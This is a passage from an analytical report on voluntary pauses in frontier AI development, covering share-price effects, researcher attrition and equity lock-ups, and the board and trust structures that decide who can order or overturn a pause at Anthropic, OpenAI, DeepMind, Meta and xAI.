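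A training pause would worry long-term investors more than short-sighted ones, because most of its cost comes later. Investors who pay 40 times last year's sales are thinking mainly about later years, so they could mark the shares down the day a pause is announced. Short-sighted investors are a greater threat to a release hold, which reduces sales almost immediately, and to safety research, which costs money now and is easy to cut.

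*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that companies invested less in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares were about to vest. Executives might therefore find a pause hardest to order just before they can sell their own shares.

Listed companies can reduce the pressure by not giving quarterly revenue forecasts, which a pause could cause them to miss. Sharma suggests that boards also ask the finance chief, before approving any launch, to model how a 90-day delay would affect cash, forecasts and pay.

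### How have share prices reacted to pauses?

There appears to be no careful study of how markets reacted to the pauses of August and September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time, so neither had an official share price.

Other companies' share prices offer a hint of how investors might react to a pause. *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, reports that AI shares fell sharply on Wall Street after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, but it gives no figures. The fall also came in a week of other alarming news, including an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. And investors were reacting to the prospect of the whole industry slowing down, which would reduce demand for chips. If one company paused alone, the effect would be different, and its rivals' shares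 might well rise.

Anthropic's first days as a listed company are no easier to interpret. The prices below come from Asianet Newsable, WGCU and The Korea Times.

| Date | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | Technology shares have been falling for weeks |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | Amodei promises to take as long as safety requires |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | The Nasdaq falls 2.2%; Apple says it is developing an AI agent |
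| 20 November, during trading | $87.28 | Nvidia falls about 6% |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | AI shares recover as Nvidia reinstates its chief executive |
| 24 November, before trading | About $82 | Three firms publish favourable ratings of Anthropic |

Anthropic's share price on the day Amodei made his promise doesn't show whether investors like or dislike caution. The shares closed 17% above the offer price but 13% below the first trade, and newly listed shares often swing this much. Analysts blamed the later fall on doubts about AI spending, not on anything Anthropic had done about safety. Robert Pavlik, a portfolio manager at Dakota Wealth, told The Korea Times that investors were sceptical of the market, not of the company.

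A proper study would estimate how far the shares moved beyond what one would expect from the rest of the market. Economists call the difference an abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here *a* is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and *b* is how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If *b* is 2 and the market falls 2%, a 4% fall in the share is normal. Economists normally estimate *a* and *b* from several months of trading, which Anthropic doesn't have yet. They would also need the exact time of each announcement, and no other big news that day.

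Even then, the effect of a short pause on the share price would be almost impossible to detect. Suppose Anthropic's shares typically move 4% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market. One announcement would have to move them by about 8% to stand out. A fall of 0.4%, the estimate above for an 11-day delay, would be detectable only by averaging about 350 similar announcements. For a three-month delay, six or so might be enough.

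Researchers could already start with unofficial prices. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put a value on Anthropic before it listed, and thezvi reports that this value fell by about 4% on the company's disappointing third-quarter revenue. If enough people were trading on those markets in August, the prices might show whether the news of Anthropic's RL halt affected its valuation. Researchers could also study the share prices of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, since each owns part of at least one developer while also competing with it, though AI developers' pauses would explain little of the movement in such large companies' share prices.

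## Would researchers leave?

Some researchers would probably leave during a long pause, but nobody is publicly known to have left OpenAI or Anthropic because of the short ones in 2026. The best-known resignation of that period came from a researcher who thought both companies were moving too fast. Staying through a long pause would take much more loyalty, and Anthropic's listing has made many of its employees rich enough to leave whenever they like.

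### Why a pause might drive people away

Top researchers say they care about access to computing power and influence over what gets built, as well as pay, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A pause can leave a specialist in large training runs with little to do while a rival offers her a run that starts next month. Axios also reports that some researchers expect AI to automate much of their work and want to use their bargaining power before it declines. If a researcher expects that decline in three years, a six-month pause uses up a sixth of her remaining time.

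Google DeepMind gives some idea of what happens when a company restricts its researchers. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun to delay some sensitive papers by six months so that competitors couldn't benefit from them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the spring of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. The figures come from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks careers through public information. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened DeepMind's appeal. But the rules can't explain the whole decline, because staff also complained about low morale and the shift from open-ended science to products, and some wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

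A pause can also lower the value of employees' unvested shares, which makes it cheaper for a rival to replace them.

California law makes it easy to accept such an offer. Since 1872 the state has refused to enforce most contracts that bar people from joining a competitor, and since 2024 it has also forbidden employers to try to enforce them. A researcher in San Francisco can resign from Anthropic on Friday and start at OpenAI on Monday. Her old employer can still sue if she takes trade secrets with her. Apple, for example, is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees, alleging that it extracted confidential information from people it was recruiting. But California courts won't block a move just because someone would inevitably use what she knows in the new job. British courts are more willing to enforce noncompete contracts, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that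 DeepMind had used them to keep some UK staff from working for competitors for up to a year on full pay.

### What a company loses with one person

A researcher who leaves takes her knowledge as well as her labour. She knows which methods worked on the last model and, often more usefully, which expensive ideas failed. Even if she never reveals a secret, she can steer her new colleagues away from mistakes.

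Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for two months. It should restart with a two-month lead. If a senior researcher leaves for the rival during the pause and saves it a month of failed experiments, the lead shrinks to one month, the same as if the company had paused for three. Nobody has measured how much time a new recruit saves, so the one-month figure is an illustration.

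A researcher's knowledge may be most valuable to competitors during a release hold. They can normally learn a lot about a new model by using it once it goes on sale. If the company doesn't release it, hiring someone who helped build it is one of the few ways to find out how it works.

Researchers also follow colleagues who leave. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for DeepMind's AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic in June 2026, two other AlphaFold researchers soon joined him. In January 2026 several senior researchers left Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, to join OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that at least two more of their colleagues were leaving within days, one of them also for OpenAI. The start-up had raised about $2 billion six months earlier, so they probably didn't leave because it was short of money. Most of a company can even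 threaten to leave at once, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

### Racing drives people away too

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He added that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

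Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger kept his job. People with nearly the same view of the danger can therefore make opposite choices, so a company can't tell from researchers' opinions who will leave.

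A pause by Anthropic alone might not have kept Coxon. He wanted the companies to coordinate, and he suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also described Anthropic as understanding the situation but trapped in a race to be first. Anthropic would still have been in that race during a pause of its own, but pausing would at least have shown him that it was willing to lose some ground.

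El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* names eight people who left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly criticised it, most of whom had worked on safety or policy. Jan Leike, who co-led the team responsible for controlling future superhuman AI, said safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo said he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to act responsibly when AI reached human level. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, so OpenAI's reputation for haste helped a competitor hire him.

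Anthropic has also lost people this way. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, though he gave no examples.

El Observador lists 12 departures of this kind since 2021, including Coxon and one of Anthropic's founders. One of the 12 left OpenAI over its agreement with the Pentagon, a reason that had little to do with the speed of development. The total is far smaller than the number of people who ordinarily move between companies, but it leaves out everyone who left for the same reasons without saying so.

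### Who signs, and who stays silent

More than 1,100 people from AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government about deliberate pacing. Zeki counts 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten large AI companies. If all the signatories were among those 20,900, they would make up about 5% of the group. The share at OpenAI and Anthropic could be much higher, because few people are likely to have signed at some of the ten companies.

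The letter is better evidence of support for a joint pause than for a pause by one company. Someone who wants the government to slow every company down could still resent an employer that stopped while its competitors carried on. Anthropic's management also treats slower development as something for the whole industry, not one company, according to thezvi's reading of its filing.

People who didn't sign may be content, or they may be afraid. Around the end of its September pause, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, one of the outside evaluators. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave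 him no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI denied that the three researchers' dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their public letter, according to Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. The researchers said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

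Money is another reason for silence. Former OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the rule in May 2024 after it became public. Employees on work visas have still more to lose, since they may have to leave the country if they lose their job and don't quickly find another.

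Capability researchers, who make models more powerful, would probably react differently from safety researchers. A halt to RL training takes away much of the capability researchers' work and may free up chips for safety researchers. A ban on internal use is harder on safety researchers, because they need to study the newest model. They are also more likely to object if the company restarts before it has fixed the problem. However, nobody has surveyed either group about a pause, and people's jobs may not predict their views. Coxon, for example, spent his career making models more capable.

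### How often researchers change employer

The most widely quoted figures on retention come from the venture capital firm SignalFire. According to Dataconomy, its 2025 report measured how many employees were still at a company after two years. The table converts these figures into yearly attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year, assuming that people leave at a steady rate.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly attrition |
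|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Fortune (2025) reported that SignalFire found engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio for moves between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to one in Anthropic's favor.

There seems to be no newer version of the two-year figures, but Zeki's data go up to August 2026. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta three. These ratios depend as much on hiring as on loyalty. If a company stopped recruiting during a pause, its ratio would fall sharply even if resignations did not increase.

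Zeki's growth figures allow an estimate of how many people leave. Since 2022 Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by about 97%. To grow that fast while hiring 22 people for each one who leaves, Anthropic would lose about seven people a year for every 100 it had at the start of the year. By the same method, OpenAI would lose about 21. The estimate is rough because it combines growth over several years with a hiring ratio for a single year, but it is consistent with SignalFire's finding that people leave OpenAI considerably more often than Anthropic.

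Anthropic's good record may not last. A company whose staff grows by 152% in a year ends it with at least 60% of them in their first year. SignalFire's 80% figure covers people who joined by about 2023, when Anthropic was small and its shares were worth far less. A source told Axios that Amodei has expressed concern that newer recruits are coming for the money and not the mission. Those recruits have not been through a bad year at the company, let alone a long pause.

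In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg personally made offers to competitors' researchers to join a new "superintelligence" unit at Meta. Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few candidates for senior posts received offers on that scale. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an automated compilation of press reports, lists 41 moves between leading developers from January 2025 to August 2026. Twenty-four of them were to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025, and Meta hired all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office.

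Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers. According to OODA Loop, Amodei said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and that his employees were staying anyway. Their staying suggests that belief in the mission can outweigh a great deal of money, which is encouraging for a company that pauses. But Anthropic was growing very fast, and its staff had good reason to think their shares would soon be worth far more. Several of Meta's expensive recruits quickly left, some for OpenAI.

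### Departures around the 2026 pauses

None of the known departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer and autumn of 2026 looks like a reaction to a pause.

| Who | When | What is known of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| A top safety and policy executive at OpenAI | Left on 24 July | OpenAI announced the exit before the Hugging Face breach |
| Brad Lightcap, formerly OpenAI's chief operating officer | Announced in August | To start a company; he said he had confidence in OpenAI |
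| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | 8 September | Both companies were racing |
| Three safety researchers at OpenAI | Around 1 October | OpenAI dismissed them |

Chang (2026) reports the first exit in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, and Infobae reports Lightcap's in *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026).

OpenAI could also still recruit. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was about to return there to work on AI systems that help build better ones, according to a report published within weeks of the breach. DeepMind, which had announced no pause, fared much worse in August, when its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years at Google to found a start-up with three other senior researchers.

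This is weak evidence about a longer pause. Few people would change jobs over a two-week interruption, and those who decided to leave might wait months for their next shares to vest. Neither company has published attrition figures for the period, and newspapers report only the departures of well-known people.

### What would a wave of resignations cost?

Suppose a company normally loses 20% of its researchers a year, the rate implied for Meta. That is about 1.8% a month. If the monthly rate is *m* and it doubles for three months, the company loses this additional share of its staff:

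(1 − *m*)³ − (1 − 2*m*)³

The company would normally lose 5.4% of its researchers in three months. If the pause doubled the attrition rate, it would lose 10.7%, about 5 percentage points more. At Anthropic's lower attrition rate, the same doubling would add less than 3 percentage points.

In a laboratory with 2,000 researchers, the additional 5% is about 100 people. That seems manageable, because a laboratory hiring as quickly as OpenAI appears to would hire that many in less than three weeks.

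However, the average is misleading if a few dozen people matter most. Nolan writes that only a relatively small group has the experience to train and improve frontier models. If 40 of the 2,000 researchers make the main decisions about large training runs, rivals would approach those 40 first. The company could then lose more of them than the two who would go if the additional leavers were a random sample. If ten of the 40 left and nobody else did, the company would lose only 0.5% of its researchers but a quarter of the people it most needs when it restarts.

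New recruits couldn't replace those ten quickly, because much of what the ten know is specific to this company's models and tools. Their departure might also persuade others that the company would not recover. A manager who watches only the overall attrition rate could therefore miss the problem until the ten had left.

### How a listing loosens the hold of unvested shares

Before a company goes public, its employees can own shares worth millions and still struggle to buy a house, because they depend on the company to arrange occasional sales. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. It has since arranged sales worth billions of dollars in total, though OpenAI's have been larger,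 according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026).

The 2025 buyback valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and the company listed at about $1.5 trillion. A grant worth $2 million in 2025 would have been worth nearly $49 million at the listing, or somewhat less because Anthropic has issued many new shares since the buyback. An employee who resigns with three-quarters of that grant vested keeps about $37 million and gives up about $12 million.

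Unvested shares worth $12 million are a much weaker reason to stay for someone who can already sell shares worth $37 million than for someone with no savings. A pause that cut the share price by 30% would also reduce the value of the unvested shares to about $8.5 million, which a rival could more easily replace.

Anthropic's employees can't sell all their shares at once, because a lock-up releases existing shares in stages. The next table groups the stages, using figures Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* took from the prospectus shortly before the listing. The dates assume the final prospectus is dated 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic set the price.

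| Stage | Date | Shares that may become eligible for sale |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 19 November 2026 | 316 million |
| Four further releases | 15 December to 2 February | 1.3 billion |
| After the annual results, in six steps | Early 2027 | 4.1 billion |
| After first-quarter results, in five steps | Starting by 17 May 2027 | 4.8 billion |
| After second-quarter results, in six steps | Summer and autumn 2027 | 3.1 billion |
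| After third-quarter results | By 18 November 2027 | 1.9 billion |

These are maximums, and not all the shares belong to staff. The first two stages, worth about $134 billion at the offer price, cover current and former employees, consultants, directors other than the founders, and some other shareholders. The seven founders must generally wait until the last stage, although they can sell up to 29% of their locked shares from May 2027 at the latest.

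Employees also face their own limits. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. (These two dates are hard to reconcile with the prospectus, which has four more releases before the annual results, though those may be meant mostly for other holders.) After that, most employees will have to use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making the plan and selling.

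The lock-up gives people little direct reason to stay, because a former employee keeps her vested shares and can sell them later. It mainly delays the day when she has enough cash to feel independent. For many employees that day will come in the first half of 2027, so a pause then would risk losing more staff than one at the end of 2026.

The trading plans could help during a pause. Employees couldn't all rush to sell on the day of the announcement, and managers could discuss the safety problem with them beforehand and worry less about insider trading. Teresa Greenip, who advises Anthropic employees on their finances, told Business Insider that the plans could make it easier for executives to talk openly about matters that affect the share price. But an employee who loses confidence during a pause may have to wait two months before selling any shares, even if the price is falling.

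OpenAI's staff will wait longer to sell shares on a public market. Friar, the finance chief, told them in August 2026 that the company would list in 2027, according to Financial Express (2026). Until then, OpenAI can decide when its employees may sell and how much, which gives it more influence over when they become financially independent. But people who want cash sooner may find Anthropic's shares more attractive.

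## Who can order a pause, and who can overturn it?

A chief executive can order a pause in an afternoon, and a majority of the board can cancel it just as quickly. Directors have wide legal freedom to order or cancel a pause, so its length depends largely on who chooses them and whether the staff will follow them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff refused to accept the board's decision to fire Sam Altman, and the decision lasted less than five days.

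### What does the law ask of directors?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet are all incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. The board runs the company or supervises the people who do. Shareholders elect directors but can't order them to start or stop a training run.

A shareholder who thinks a pause wasted money can sue the directors on the company's behalf. The court will start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. To overcome it, the shareholder has to show that the directors had a personal stake in the decision, acted in bad faith or were grossly careless about finding out the facts. Otherwise the court won't ask whether the pause was wise. Most large companies also have a charter clause that spares directors from paying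 damages for carelessness.

A safety pause is easy to defend under this rule, because a dangerous model can bring lawsuits, lost customers and government bans. Directors of an ordinary company would have a weaker defence if they said the pause would never benefit shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified advertising site, whose two controlling shareholders wanted to protect its community spirit from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company can't openly aim not to maximise its value for shareholders. Meta's or Alphabet's directors should therefore record a business reason for a pause, which they could usually find easily.

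Shareholders can't easily use the same law to force a pause. One Meta investor argued in court that the company's directors should consider the harm Meta does to the other companies in a typical investor's portfolio. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2024 because directors are responsible for the value of their own company. An investor who sued over fears that AI will damage the whole economy would probably lose for the same reason.

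Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion, because Delaware's statute has no rule for how they should balance profit against the public purpose. It protects any decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

Members of the public can't sue over this balance, even if the company's models harm them, though they can bring an ordinary injury claim. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company can sue over it. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, a 2% stake would cost about $22 billion, and $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares. The listing has therefore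 given many more people the right to sue, probably including quite a few employees.

Shareholders could sue over a pause or a refusal to pause, but either case would be hard to win. Since 2020, getting the balance wrong has not in itself counted as bad faith under the statute, so directors without a conflict of interest would rarely have to pay damages. Owning shares doesn't automatically count as a conflict, so a founder with billions of dollars at stake can vote against a pause and usually keep this protection.

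Directors who refuse to pause face a greater legal risk if they ignore warnings. They have a duty to set up some system for learning about the company's most serious dangers and to respond to what they learn. The closest precedent is a shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety, treated the first crash as a public relations problem and didn't seriously consider grounding the aircraft until after the second. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

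Such cases hardly ever reach a verdict. In 2025, Meta's directors settled a suit over users' privacy on the second day of trial, and a source expected their liability insurance to pay, according to LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*.

Directors who study the evidence and then pause run very little risk of personal liability, and those who study it and decline to pause run only slightly more. The risk for directors who decline grows after an incident like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, because a court would then ask what they did about a danger they had clearly been told about.

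### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had unusually complete authority in 2023. It governed a non-profit that controlled the commercial company, its legal duty was to the non-profit's mission, and investors had no vote.

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman in a video call, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company and supplied its computing power, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the technology chief, became interim chief executive.

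Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to bring Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, later testified that the board considered other options, including a merger with Anthropic. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Soon after, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

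On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The letter said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. It also claimed the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

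The staff also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and Altman's return offered the best chance of reviving it. Nobody can say how many employees signed for the money, out of loyalty or because their colleagues had.

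Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four to stay. The share sale went ahead early the next year.

The people involved still disagree about what caused the dispute, but it wasn't about a pause. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded that trust had broken down, but that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not lead to the dismissal.

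The OpenAI board's decision failed because the employees could move to Microsoft together, not because a court or shareholder vote overturned it. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the chips to run it, so the employees could have resumed much of their work there within weeks. Otherwise, they would have needed to find another employer with billions of dollars' worth of computing. Microsoft needed them too, because it had few of the people who knew how to improve the technology.

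A pause ordered by a popular chief executive would be much less likely to provoke a revolt. The 2023 OpenAI crisis is a better guide to a pause that directors impose on a chief executive who opposes it, especially if they dismiss him for refusing. Those directors could at least explain their reason. OpenAI's directors gave almost none, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty and the value of their shares.

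Moving a whole company would be harder now. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi, about seven times as many as OpenAI had back then. But a rival might need only the few dozen people who know how to run the largest training jobs, and Amazon or Google could easily hire them.

### Who chooses the directors now?

The table below shows who holds the formal power at each developer.

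| Developer | Who chooses most of the directors | Could anyone impose a pause on the person in charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, the directors the Trust elects |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | Yes, the board; a foundation committee can also stop releases |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through their votes in Alphabet | Yes, Alphabet's management or board |
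| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board could, but he could replace it |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | The board could, but he could replace it |

### Anthropic: the founders' share and the Trust

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the directors through a single Class T share it owns, The Tech Portal reports. Shareholders elect the other three, but the founders own a single Class F share that always carries 50.1% of that vote. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, take two of these seats, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

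The Class F share has no claim on profits, and Anthropic can't dilute its votes by selling more ordinary shares. The founders' ordinary shares make up only about 13% of outstanding stock, so the founders have much more power than a stake that size would normally give them.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders deadlock, the share is voted in the same proportions as everyone else's, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A tie can't happen if all seven vote, but if one had left, the other six could split three against three over a director who supported a pause. The other shareholders would then in effect choose.

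The founders have less legal power over a pause than the 50.1% figure suggests. Shareholders don't vote on training runs, so the Class F share doesn't let the founders directly order or end a pause. It lets them fill three of the seven board seats and block a hostile takeover or a shareholder campaign to remove those three directors.

If Amodei ordered a six-month pause and the other two shareholder-elected directors supported him, only the Trust's four directors could overturn it, and all four would have to vote against him. Nobody could buy enough shares to change the result. The four answer to trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, so they have less reason than most directors to side with impatient investors.

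If the Trust wanted a pause and Amodei refused, the trustees couldn't order one or dismiss him themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they would have to persuade or replace the four directors they elect. Those four could then outvote the other three to order the pause, and could replace Amodei if he ignored it. The Los Angeles Times calls this situation one of the murkier parts of the arrangement, because nobody knows what would happen if the trustees lost confidence in the founders' commitment to safety.

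Thezvi reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support. Anthropic allowed for something similar when it announced the Trust in 2023, saying that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Employees vote through Class E shares, which have no financial value and count only on a few special matters, presumably including changes to the Trust. Thezvi reports that employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, so those who pledged the most would have the most say. They may be more willing than the average employee to lose money for safety, but many of them probably also joined early and trust the founders.

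So the Trust could probably start a pause against the founders' wishes but might not be able to keep it going. The Trust would need staff support, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, but unlike OpenAI's staff, Anthropic's could also defeat it with a formal vote.

The way trustees are chosen also limits the Trust's independence. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Cuéllar is a former California Supreme Court justice. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. CNA says the Trust also advises managers on major decisions about AI risks.

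The trustees are experienced, but none is known for building frontier models, so they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to tell them when a model was dangerous. Thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's own safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

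The founders added their Class F share after Anthropic's first draft prospectus, which left control with the Trust, Legal 500 reports. The share will start to lapse once fewer than three founders or their successors remain, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the transition will take about three years. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. Shareholders angry about a pause could then replace only about a third of the board each year, and the Trust would still elect the majority.

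### OpenAI: the foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, but Microsoft's shares don't let it choose the board.

If Altman ordered a pause, the company's directors could overturn it, and the foundation could replace the directors who did so. The foundation could also appoint directors who wanted a pause and have them impose one on Altman. The two boards are unlikely to disagree, because they have nearly the same members. When the new structure took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

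The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. OpenAI agreed to this with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to decide whether to oppose its restructuring. It also agreed that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. That protects a pause better than ordinary public benefit law does, because a director can't vote to resume on the grounds that shareholders are losing money.

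The OpenAI committee's clearest power is over releases, so it is much better suited to holding a release than to pausing training. It also supervises model development and can require safeguards, but its power to stop a training run is less certain. The summer and September pauses of 2026 mainly involved models in training or internal use, so its power over releases would not have covered them.

Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee could ask for a delay until OpenAI had put particular safeguards in place. He wouldn't say whether it had ever done so. Managers who know the committee can block a release may hold it back themselves, so the committee could have some effect even if it has never used its power.

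The attorneys general are a more independent check than the foundation, because OpenAI doesn't choose them and they can go to court to enforce the agreement. But they would probably act months after a disagreement over a model, since they have little technical staff of their own.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, can pause a project, but Alphabet's board or its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could tell him to resume. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes in Alphabet, so they can decide who sits on its board. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give it more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal.

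At Meta, Zuckerberg can both order a pause and end it. He is chief executive and controls about 61% of the votes, according to Fakti's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*. Shareholders couldn't remove him for wanting a long pause. The directors could in theory overrule him if he refused to pause, but he could replace them.

Musk has similar power over xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's listing in June concentrated power in his hands. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's value of about $1.75 trillion, shareholders could need more than $50 billion of shares to sue.

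xAI also shows that a company can abandon a public purpose. It began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. Anthropic would find this harder, because Delaware normally requires the board to propose such a change and shareholders to approve it. The founders have enough votes to approve it but would need at least one of the Trust's directors to help propose it.

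### Does founder control protect a pause?

The case for founder control is that other shareholders can't punish founders for losing money. Technology companies often give founders extra votes to shield them from shareholder pressure, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes. Anthropic's prospectus says its structure could make it harder to take over the company or remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

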